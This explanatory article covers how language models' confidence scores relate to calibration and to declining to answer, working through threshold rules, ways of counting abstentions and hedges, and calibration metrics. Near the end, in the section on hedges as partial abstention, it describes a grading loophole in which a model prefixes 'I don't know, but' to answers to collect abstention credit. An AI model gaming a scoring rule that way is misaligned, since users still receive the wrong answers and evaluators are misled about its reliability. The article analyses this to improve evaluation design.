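# Calibration and abstention in large language models: how far confidence scores predict when a model declines to answer

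## What do confidence, calibration and abstention mean for a language model?

A large language model generates text one piece at a time, using probabilities learned from a large body of writing. It can answer a factual question fluently whether or not the answer is right, so researchers look for signs of which answers to trust. Confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the model's probability that its answer is correct. Calibration is how closely these numbers match the share of answers that are correct. Abstention is declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know", because the model lacks the knowledge or the grounds to answer. Good calibration does not by itself imply that a model will abstain when it should, though people often infer this. The inference also requires an assumption about what the model does with its confidence.

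A user can ask a language model for someone's birthday and how sure it is of the date, which gives a confidence. The user can also tell the model to say so if it doesn't know the date, and the model must then decide whether to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) tried a version of the second prompt on DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model. They asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, only "if you know". The model gave a different date in each of three attempts (03-07, 15-06 and 01-01), all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

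A model's replies to the two prompts can disagree because it generates each one separately. It could report 5% confidence in a date under the first prompt and give the same date without comment under the second. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction that fits this case. It borrows from research on human and animal decisions to separate the stage of forming a confidence from the stage of comparing it with a threshold in order to act.

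### Where a confidence number comes from

Before a model emits a token (a word or part of a word), it computes a probability for every token it could emit next. Token-probability confidence uses these probabilities directly. The method works best when the possible answers are few and fixed in form. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, labelled the options in each question with letters and measured the probability of each letter. Without a list of options, an answer's probability is split among its possible wordings. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but each wording gets only part of the probability, so a low probability may reflect the choice of phrasings rather than doubt about the fact.

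Kumaran and colleagues turned SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, into a four-option test and read the model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 4 at the point where the answer begins. They then rescaled the model's raw scores by a constant, fitted on 1,000 separate questions to make confidence match accuracy more closely. The confidence they report therefore depends partly on their adjustment, though the rescaling doesn't change how answers rank by confidence. The method requires access to token probabilities, which some commercial providers withhold.

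Verbal confidence needs no such access, because the user asks the model for it. This makes it the usual choice for closed models, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note about their own experiments in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* The wording of the request varies. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model the question, the options and its earlier answer, and had it pick one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale. However, the reported figure is itself generated text, and Wang and colleagues concede that a model's internal probability may differ from it and may better fit the model's decision to answer.

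P(True) combines the two methods. The experimenter samples an answer from the model, asks the model whether that answer is true or false, and reads the probability of "true". This requires token probabilities, but only for one word, and it avoids the paraphrase problem because the proposed answer is fixed. Kadavath and colleagues found that judging its own answers is harder for a model than judging answers from elsewhere, since models tend to rate their own samples as plausible. Showing the model several of its other attempts before it judged one of them helped. Putting worked examples in the prompt also helped, though it improved calibration more than the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. This requires extra training, but it gives a confidence score before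 the model answers.

The fourth method is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the sampling, and count how often the answers agree. On the birthday question no date came up twice, a fairly clear warning that didn't require asking the model for a percentage. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it does take more computation and some way to decide whether two replies mean the same thing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, used a minimal version in which the model generates two responses, the same model judges whether they are consistent, and the answer is withheld if they are not. The method fails when a model repeats the same mistake every time, because the wrong answers then agree perfectly.

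These methods can give different numbers for the same answer from the same model, so a claim that a model "is 80% confident" is incomplete without the method used to measure confidence.

### Calibration on a hundred questions

Calibration is usually explained with the example of a weather forecaster, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid. Under Dawid's 1982 criterion, a forecaster is calibrated if, among all the days given a particular probability of rain, it rains on about that fraction of them. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if, among all the questions it answers with a particular confidence, it gets about that fraction right.

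Suppose a model answers 100 questions and assigns 95% confidence to 40 of its answers, 80% to another 40, and 60% to the remaining 20. If it is perfectly calibrated, 38 answers in the top group are right, 32 in the middle group and 12 in the bottom group. If only 24 of the middle group were right, the model would be overconfident there, with 80% confidence but 60% accuracy. A calibration score summarizes such gaps between confidence and accuracy in a single number.

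Calibration is a property of a set of answers. One wrong answer at 95% confidence doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, since a calibrated model gets one in twenty of those answers wrong. Calibration is also measured only on the questions a model answers. The model in the example answered all 100 questions, and it could answer the next 100 as well, including those where its confidence is 10%, and still be perfectly calibrated.

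### Abstention and coverage

Definitions of abstention vary. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines it as refusal to answer a query, including refusal of harmful requests. For questions about confidence, a narrower definition is more useful, in which the model declines because it lacks the answer or adequate grounds for one. This excludes safety refusals, which can come from a model that has the answer, and hedges such as "probably 3 July, but I'm not certain", which still give one.

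Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers, so a model that abstains on 20 of 100 questions has 80% coverage. Coverage alone is nearly meaningless, because a program can reach full coverage by always guessing or avoid all errors by always printing "I don't know". *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) therefore pairs coverage with selective risk, the average penalty for mistakes among the cases a system answers. (A reject option classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories and may decline to sort some of them.) Abstaining on the right cases lowers selective risk but also reduces coverage.

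### The rule for when to abstain

How much coverage is worth giving up depends on what a mistake costs. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an error cost L points, and an abstention earn 0. If the probability of being correct is p, the expected score from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

Abstaining brings 0 for certain. Answering is better when p(1 + L) is greater than L, that is, when

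p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. With L = 1 it is 1/2, so answering is better than abstaining whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. With L = 3 it is 3/4, and with L = 9 it is 9/10. At L = 3 and p = 0.75, the expected gain is 0.75 and the expected loss is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so answering and abstaining have the same expected score. With L = 0 the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, as in ordinary accuracy grading.

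A designer can also use the formula to set the penalty for a chosen threshold t, which gives L = t/(1 − t). In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed stating both the threshold and the penalty in the prompt. Their later paper describes the same incentive without a penalty, where errors earn nothing and abstaining earns t. If "I don't know" earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, a guess makes sense only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

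This reasoning long predates language models. Franc and colleagues credit the cost-based form to Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives an optimum rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject a case. In the usual notation, the penalty is 1 for an error, c for a rejection and 0 for a correct decision, and the system should decide only when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. Setting c = 1/(1 + L) gives the threshold above. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c = 0.2, a probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as one of 0.96, so it is enough to know that the probability exceeds 0.8.

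So the rule can work without a perfect probability for every question. Franc and colleagues show that a score which ranks cases correctly by risk is enough, provided someone finds the right cut-off on that score's scale. Calibration matters when the cut-off is computed from the stakes. A threshold of 0.75, for example, is correct only if answers scored at 0.75 are right three times in four. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing image classification, makes the corresponding point that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities it uses contain errors.

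Applied to the 100 calibrated answers, the rule gives these results:

| Cost of an error (L) | Threshold (t) | Questions answered | Right / wrong | Score under the rule | Score if all 100 are answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 82 / 18 | 64 | 64 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 80 | 70 / 10 | 40 | 28 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 40 | 38 / 2 | 20 | −80 |

The confidence numbers are the same in all three rows, but as the penalty for a mistake, L, rises, the best coverage drops from 100% to 40%. In practice L is hard to determine because some mistakes do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with an invented capacity limit for a lift.

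### Why calibration came to stand in for declining

Calibration is easier to measure than abstention. An experimenter needs only questions with known answers and a confidence score for each reply, and on multiple-choice tests a program can do all the scoring. To measure abstention, the experimenter has to read what the model wrote and decide whether a reply such as "I can't be sure, though I believe it was 1912" counts as declining, and two careful readers may disagree.

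There was also a theoretical reason to infer abstention from calibration. If a calibrated model applied the threshold rule to its own confidence, then for a given L it would decline exactly the questions on which answering loses points on average, and nobody would need to observe it declining. Engineers had been building systems this way for years. Wen and colleagues describe the typical method as estimating confidence and having the model abstain when the estimate falls below a threshold.

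When a system is arranged to abstain below a confidence threshold, an engineer supplies the comparison with the threshold. A chatbot that receives a question directly has no such component unless training produced something that works like one, and whether it did cannot be inferred from a calibration score. Wang and colleagues observe that earlier work on model uncertainty mostly scored the confidence reports and seldom tested whether models use them to choose actions when the payoffs change. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues defined a model as having "behavioral calibration" if it abstains whenever its chance of being correct is below the stated target. An auditor can test for this by comparing accuracy and error rates at several targets, without asking the model for its confidence. Kalai and colleagues were noncommittal about whether existing models have this property.

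### Three questions about declining

The score depends on which questions the model declines as well as how many. In the example with L = 3, a model following the rule declines the 20 questions it would answer with 60% confidence and scores 40. A model that declined 20 questions at random would have the same coverage but score about 22 on average, which is worse than the 28 it would get by never abstaining.

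A model whose confidence ranks its answers perfectly can still decline too many or too few questions. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, a model that answers only the 40 questions on which it is 95% confident scores 36, when answering every question would have scored 64. Kumaran and colleagues fit a curve to each model's choices to measure two things separately. The curve's steepness shows how strongly confidence predicts abstention, and the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain serves as its implicit threshold.

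Testing whether a model answers fewer questions when errors are penalised more heavily takes at least two stated penalties, because at a single penalty a fixed habit can look like judgement. Suppose a model always answers the same 80 questions, those on which its confidence is at least 80%. With a penalty of 1 point per error it scores 60, close to the best possible 64, and with a penalty of 3 it answers exactly the questions that the best strategy would. With a penalty of 9 it scores −20, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

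## When has a model declined, and when has it only hedged?

Researchers must sort a model's replies into answers and abstentions before they can calculate coverage and the scores above. Two researchers who sort the same replies by different rules can report different abstention rates without either making a mistake.

### Five kinds of reply

Suppose a user asks when a certain bridge opened, and the correct year is 1912. The model might answer plainly ("It opened in 1912") or hedge ("Probably 1912, though I can't be certain"). Both replies give a year. The model might instead abstain ("I don't know when it opened"), ask for clarification ("Do you mean the road bridge or the railway bridge?") or refuse on safety grounds ("I can't share details about critical infrastructure"). These three replies all count as declining because none gives the year, but they differ in what the user can do next.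 After a request for clarification, for example, the user can say which bridge they meant and get an answer on the next turn.

Real replies can be hard to sort into these categories. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT began by noting that the letters can mean different things depending on context, as if it were about to ask for clarification, but then offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", which is wrong. Kalai and colleagues count asking for more context as a way of abstaining, so ChatGPT would have abstained if it had followed the same opening with a question to the user.

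In their survey, Wen and colleagues define abstention as refusal to answer a query and treat it as a spectrum. They list five ways a model can abstain: saying that it cannot assist, disputing the question, setting out several views without preferring one, answering cautiously with a disclaimer because of some perceived risk, and withholding a concrete answer for lack of knowledge or certainty. The list includes replies that a stricter reader would count as attempts, since a cautious answer with a disclaimer is still an answer. Wen and colleagues use the term partial abstention for replies that both decline and answer, such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". They exclude replies that ignore or reframe the question, which they regard as failures to follow instructions.

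They also give three grounds on which a system should abstain. The query may be at fault, because it is ambiguous, lacks context, or asks for something nobody could know. The model may lack the knowledge, so that its answer would probably be wrong. Or human values may count against answering, which covers requests for the model's personal opinions as well as threats to safety, privacy or fairness. Wen and colleagues score each ground between 0 and 1, with a for how answerable the query is, c for the model's confidence and h for how well the query and the answer fit human values. The degree of abstention, r, is then

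r = 1 if any of a, c and h is 0,

r = 0 if all of them are 1,

r = M(a, c, h) in every other case,

where M is a rule that the system's designer chooses. If the bridge question is clear and harmless (a = h = 1) and the model's confidence is 0.7, everything depends on M. One designer might let the model answer with a hedge, and another might set a threshold of 0.75 and withhold the answer. Taken literally, the formula guarantees a full answer only at a confidence of exactly 1, so nearly every reply about an uncertain fact could involve some abstention. That breadth suits a survey of many kinds of system, but an evaluator still has to decide which replies to count.

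The wording of a reply does not always show why a model declined. A model asked for a bridge's opening date could output "I can't help with that" because it lacks the information or because it was trained to avoid questions about infrastructure. The difference matters for a study of confidence because only a lack of information should show up as low confidence.

### Two rules for counting abstentions

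An evaluator can use a declaration rule, which counts a reply as an abstention if it contains words such as "I don't know", or a content rule, which counts it as one if it gives no answer, whatever its wording. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) applied one rule of each kind to the same replies from small open models.

For the declaration rule, Moon used a short program that searches a reply's first sentence for ten phrases, including "I don't know", "not sure", "unable to answer" and "unknown". If it finds none, it marks the reply correct if the accepted answer appears in the text and wrong otherwise. For the content rule, a language model labelled each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted, and Moon counted "not attempted" as abstention.

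Five invented replies to the bridge question show how the rules come apart:

| Reply | Declaration rule | Content rule |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know, but my best guess is 1912." | abstention | correct answer |
| "The records are incomplete and sources differ." | wrong answer | abstention |
| "Probably 1912, though I can't be certain." | correct answer | correct answer |
| "Do you mean the road bridge or the railway bridge?" | wrong answer | abstention |
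| "The architect is unknown, but the bridge opened in 1912." | abstention | correct answer |

Each rule counts two of the five replies as abstentions, so coverage is 60% under both, but no reply counts as an abstention under both rules. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, the replies total −5 points under the declaration rule (one correct, two wrong) and +3 under the content rule (three correct, none wrong). The last reply is a confident answer, but the program counts it as an abstention because it contains the word "unknown". A longer list of phrases would catch more of the abstentions that aren't stated outright, but it would also misclassify more answers like this one.

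The content rule also requires a judgment about how much doubt an answer can express before it counts as an abstention. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) instructs an automated judge not to label a response an abstention when the model answers the question as written "without sufficiently expressing caveats or uncertainty". A judge following these instructions could well label "Probably 1912, though I can't be certain" an abstention, which neither of Moon's rules would do.

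### How far the counts diverge in practice

Moon asked 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) 1,000 trivia questions. The checkpoints came from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated a scoring rule of the kind Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a threshold of 0.75. On average, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence and gave no answer, so they were abstentions under both rules. Another 7.7% gave no answer but did not declare an abstention there, and 1.6% declared one but answered anyway. The content rule therefore counts about 20% of replies as abstentions, and the declaration rule about 14%.

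The average hides a sharp difference between model families. The checkpoints of OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, usually declared their abstentions, while those of Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and SmolLM3 almost never did. In the released version of Tulu 3, for example, 5.1% of replies were undeclared abstentions and 0.1% were declared ones. A researcher who searched for phrases that declare an abstention would find almost none in the released versions of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. That result is close to the truth for Tulu 3, but SmolLM3 left about one question in ten unanswered.

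Even for OLMo 3, the two rules disagree more often than their overall rates suggest. Of the released version's 1,000 replies, the content rule counts 702 as abstentions and the declaration rule counts 623, but the rules disagree on 207. In 143 of these the model gave no answer but did not say it was abstaining, and in the other 64 it announced an abstention and then answered. With the same 3-point penalty for errors, the model averaged −0.23 under a score that uses the content rule and −0.54 under one that uses the declaration rule. The two scores also differ in which version of an answer they mark, but Moon attributes 0.27 of the 0.31 difference to the coding of abstentions alone. The main reason is that the declaration-based score treats the 143 evasive replies as answers and marks them by what the model had answered when told never to abstain. Those answers were right 18% of the time,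 so each evasive reply loses an average of 0.82 × 3 − 0.18, or about 2.3 points.

Some undeclared abstentions may have been cut off before reaching an answer, rather than being decisions to withhold one. Moon capped replies at 256 tokens, and about a quarter of the released OLMo 3's undeclared abstentions reached that limit. The largest disagreement in the study, on the reasoning model RL-Zero General, is also hard to interpret. The content rule counted 20% of its replies as abstentions, and the declaration rule counted 1%. The model never marks where its reasoning ends, so Moon graded the whole transcript, and the first sentence may be part of the reasoning rather than the answer. Moon does not explain the difference.

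To find out which grader to trust, Moon labelled 240 randomly chosen replies without knowing which model had written them or what the graders had decided. The grader that applies the content rule matched the final labels on 97.1% of replies, and the phrase-matching program matched them on 83.8%. Moon also labelled 60 replies on which the two disagreed, and there the content-rule grader matched 86.7% and the program 10.0%. The final labels are partly the work of AI, because a Claude model rated the same 300 replies separately and Moon then settled the eight cases in which they differed. Some of the program's lower agreement comes from marking correct answers wrong, since it looks only for an exact match. Some probably also comes from its definition of abstention, since it looks for declarations while the labels record whether the reply contains an answer.

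Other evaluations show that a content-based judge isn't reliable everywhere. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a human annotator agreed with the automated judge on 84 of 100 replies to unanswerable questions. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, only the judge labeled the reply an abstention. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when not to act, used a judge that differed from the majority of three human annotators on only 4 of 200 responses. In all four, the judge labeled the response an abstention and the majority did not. Part of that agreement came from revising the judge's definition of abstention. The judge had at first missed cases where an agent blocks the problematic step of a task and completes the safe ones, and the researchers then added this partial abstention to what it should count. The three annotators disagreed among themselves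 on 17 of the 200 responses, despite having the same instructions.

The choice of rule also affects how well a model seems to choose which questions to decline, so a researcher could report either a mild or a serious weakness from the same replies. Moon compared the questions each model declined with the same number of questions on which its P(True) was lowest. Only four of the 12 checkpoints had enough abstentions to analyse under the declaration rule. Under the content rule, those four lost about 10 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than they would have lost by declining the questions with the lowest P(True). Under the declaration rule, they lost about 30 more. The phrase-matching program also marks correctness differently, so the coding of abstentions may not explain the whole change.

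Restricting the reply format removes most of the ambiguity. When Moon added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain", the rules disagreed on just 0.4% of replies. But the added line also raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, so it changes the behaviour under study.

### Measuring whether hedges mean anything

Both of Moon's rules assign a hedged answer to a single category, which discards the hedge. Other researchers study whether the words of doubt carry information, using two standards that differ in what they compare the words with.

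Linguistic calibration compares a model's hedges with how often its answers are right. If a model attaches "probably" to 100 answers and readers take "probably" to mean about 70%, then about 70 of those answers should be right. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2022) pursued this with two components, as Wen and colleagues describe it: a calibrator trained to produce a confidence score, and a language model fine-tuned so that the system can control how confident its wording sounds. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a text linguistically calibrated if its readers can make calibrated predictions about related questions.

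This standard requires some agreement on what hedging words mean. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) builds a lexicon that gives each hedging expression a distribution of perceived confidence instead of a single number, since one reader may take a phrase to mean 60% confidence and another 80%. Language models stand in for human raters. A model then rewrites an answer using hedges that match a given confidence level, while keeping the answer's meaning. These hedges are edits to a finished answer, and they can be no better than the confidence estimate behind them.

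Faithfulness measures how well the doubt a model expresses matches its own uncertainty, regardless of whether the answer is true. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, trace the idea to a 2024 paper by Yona and other co-authors. Under their definition, "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" should mean that it would probably give a conflicting one.

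A model can therefore meet one standard and fail the other. If it dates the bridge to 1921 in all ten attempts, "I'm confident it was 1921" is faithful but false. Yona and colleagues call such cases honest mistakes and argue that only more knowledge can fix them. A model that is right 60% of the time could attach "I'm about 60% sure" to every answer. Its hedges would be perfectly calibrated on average, but they wouldn't help a user decide which answers to check, and they would be unfaithful on any question where the model always gives the same answer.

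In practice, models hedge little unless a prompt encourages them to. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), Ulmer and colleagues (2025) found that models tend to sound helpful and decisive rather than express uncertainty. Researchers have tried to correct this by fine-tuning and by prompting. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) used prompts that direct a model to attend to its own uncertainty. One prompt in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model choose from a fixed set of expressions, each with a number attached, such as 0.92 for "almost certain", 0.69 for "probably" and 0.21 for "unlikely".

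Without a supplied dictionary, a model might still use hedges consistently in its own way. Its "perhaps" could signal more confidence than a person's and still be useful, as long as it always signalled about the same amount. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets, using the confidence measure from *MetaFaith*. For that measure, the model is sampled repeatedly, and a judge model checks whether each further response contradicts a given sentence. If 2 of 10 do, the model's confidence in that sentence is 0.8. A phrase's value for a given model and dataset is the average confidence of all the sentences in which it appears. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its value is 0.7.

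These values predicted the model's actual confidence fairly well on new questions from the same dataset, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets, the average error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, roughly the distance between "about even" and "very good chance" in the dictionary above. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose less, from 0.08 to 0.12, but its phrases also had nearly identical values within each dataset, so the smaller increase may be partly because it uses different phrases for the same confidence.

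The models appeared better at keeping their phrases in the same order from one dataset to the next, in large part because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When they left out unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it barely changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, then, whether a sentence contains a hedge is a more dependable signal than which hedge it contains. These results describe hedging on request, since the prompt told the models to mark their uncertainty.

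### Is a hedge a partial abstention?

A model can't perfectly tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so if it withholds every doubtful answer, it also withholds many correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and found that reducing errors to 5% by abstention alone meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. Hedging keeps those answers available while signalling that the model is unsure of them. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor distinguishing a diagnosis from a hypothesis, and they propose reserving the word "hallucination" for errors that a model delivers without appropriate qualification.

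Another argument for hedging rather than declining is that a model usually lacks information about how much an error would matter to the user. If "probably" reliably meant 70%, users could apply their own thresholds. A pub-quiz player could use the answer, and an engineer could look it up. However, Liu and Cohan's evidence suggests that users could take a hedge as a sign to be careful but could not safely read a percentage into it.

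The main objection to counting a hedge as an abstention is that the user still receives a claim and may act on it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests how often this happens. The experimenters attached hedges to exactly those turns in a joint task that were wrong, which no real system could do. People's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%. Their rating of how confident the turns sounded fell by 50 points out of 100, but their rating of whether the turns were correct fell by only 17. An abstention would have left nothing to accept, so by this measure hedging achieved about two-fifths of the reduction that abstaining would have. The sample was small, at 36 hedged turns.

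In a more realistic version, the hedges were placed using an uncertainty estimate, which missed some of the errors. People accepted those missed errors slightly more often than before (62% against 56%). A six-point change in an experiment of this size calls for caution, but the direction makes sense, because once some statements carry a warning, readers may take its absence as reassurance. Abstention could have the same side effect if users come to assume that a model that sometimes declines is right whenever it answers.

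Grading hedged answers as abstentions would also create a loophole. If a model is 60% likely to be right on each of 100 questions, answering them all plainly earns about 60 points. Under the rule that gives an abstention 75% of the credit for a correct answer, the model could earn 75 points by putting "I don't know, but" in front of the same answers, and its users would still receive about 40 wrong ones. Grading the answer itself closes the loophole, but then a wrong answer with a warning scores the same as a confident wrong answer.

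Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own proposal. They criticize right-or-wrong grading partly because it gives no credit for expressing uncertainty appropriately, but their replacement has only three outcomes (correct, incorrect and abstain), so it has no category for such answers either. They call this scheme "deliberately simple" and say that evaluations should be adapted to handle phrases such as "I would guess". Until then, evaluators can at least record hedged answers separately. The annotators for *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around questions that a model should decline, did something similar when they sorted 300 responses into full abstentions, partial abstentions and non-abstentions. With separate counts, readers can add the hedged answers to either the abstentions or the attempts, depending on whether they consider hedging a kind of declining.

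## What does a calibration score measure, and what does it leave out?

Once researchers have separated answers from abstentions, they can compare the model's confidence in each answer with whether it was right. Four common scores for this are expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score, AUROC, and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). Each measures a different property of the confidence numbers, and none of their formulas includes the model's decision to answer or decline.

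Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It gives 40 answers a confidence of 0.9 (36 right), 30 a confidence of 0.6 (18 right), and 30 a confidence of 0.2 (6 right).

### Four scores for the same answers

To calculate ECE, a researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, with more weight on fuller bins:

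ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The sum runs over the bins, n is the number of answers in a bin, and N is the total number of answers. An ECE of 0.05 means confidence differs from accuracy by five percentage points on average. In the example, accuracy equals confidence in every bin, so ECE is 0.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends partly on how many bins are used to group answers by confidence. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) measured the confidence of five small Qwen2.5 models in several ways, including with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity before the model answers. On the same 842 questions, the probe's ECE was 0.034 with 10 bins and 0.050 with 15.

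ECE computed without bins can change abruptly. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and half are right, ECE is 0. If the confidence then shifts to 0.501 for the right answers and 0.499 for the wrong ones, ECE jumps to 0.499, though no user would notice the difference. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, give this sensitivity as a reason to look for other measures.

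The Brier score needs no bins because it grades each answer separately:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The example's average is 0.156. Statisticians call this score a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a model with a 70% chance of being right gets its best expected score by reporting exactly 0.7. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) records this criticism.

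AUROC ignores the size of the numbers and uses only their order. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes it in terms of pairs, each made up of one right answer and one wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half the ties) / all pairs

The example has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,728 pairs, and the two are tied in 504. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (1,728 + 252) / 2,400 = 0.825. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

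AUARC also depends on order, but it describes what happens when someone throws answers away. Wang and colleagues define it as

AUARC = ∫₀¹ A(r) dr,

where A(r) is the accuracy of the answers that remain after discarding the fraction r with the lowest confidence. In the example, accuracy is 60% with nothing discarded, 77% without the 30 least certain answers, and 90% without the next 30. Averaged over every possible fraction, it is 0.81.

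The best possible AUARC for a model with 60% accuracy is 0.91, which requires discarding every wrong answer before any correct one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this perfect ordering as their benchmark. They also report an objection that area scores like this favour models that were accurate to begin with. In Wang and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Flash has an AUARC of 0.52 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, and 0.96 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Most of that difference probably reflects how many questions the model got right, rather than how well its confidence ranked its answers.

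### Perfect calibration without any ranking

If the model had given the same 100 answers with a confidence of 0.6 on each, they would all fall into a single group, with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy.

| Score | Confidence of 0.9, 0.6 or 0.2 | Confidence of 0.6 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.156 | 0.240 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.825 | 0.500 |
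| AUARC (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.60 |

ECE is perfect in both columns. But a constant confidence score is useless for choosing which answers to withhold, since any threshold either lets them all through or blocks them all. Several recent papers, including *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *CALIBER* (2026), warn about this case and therefore report AUROC alongside ECE.

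The Brier score does separate the two columns, and a standard decomposition shows why:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is a squared version of the calibration gap, so it is 0 in both columns. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. It is 0 for the constant confidence. For the varied confidences it is 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.6)² + 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.6)² + 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.6)² = 0.084, which is the whole difference between 0.240 and 0.156.

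Real confidence measures can come close to this extreme. Ghosh and colleagues compared verbal confidence, which the models chose from five labels ranging from "certain" to "no idea", with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. On the 842 questions with both measures, the ECE with 10 bins was 0.033 for verbal confidence and 0.068 for sampling agreement. But sampling agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The models were right on only 28% of these questions, and verbal confidence, after calibration, stayed close to that figure. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never rose above 0.5. Sampling agreement would therefore be the better guide to which of these questions to decline, despite its worse ECE.

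A model's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones well even when its expected calibration error is high. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found this in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families. Such a model could decline the questions it is likely to get wrong if someone found a suitable confidence cut-off.

### Recalibration mostly keeps the order

Engineers can often lower a high ECE without retraining the model. One method, which Kumaran and colleagues used, is temperature scaling. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant, T. A T above 1 makes an overconfident model's confidence scores less extreme.

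For a yes-or-no probability such as P(True), setting T = 2 replaces the odds with their square root. Suppose the model in the example had originally reported 0.988, 0.692 and 0.059 for its three groups, with the same answers right and wrong, giving an ECE of 0.105. Those confidences correspond to odds of 81, 2.25 and 1/16. The square roots are 9, 1.5 and 1/4, which correspond to probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. ECE falls to 0, but AUROC stays at 0.825 because the ranking of the answers by confidence hasn't changed.

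Rabanser and Papernot point out that if an adjustment preserves the order of the scores, a system that uses a cut-off to answer only the 40% of questions with the highest scores will answer the same 40% afterwards, with the same accuracy. They cite earlier studies that disagreed about whether calibration helps or harms abstention, and argue that the effect depends on whether the calibration method changes the ranking.

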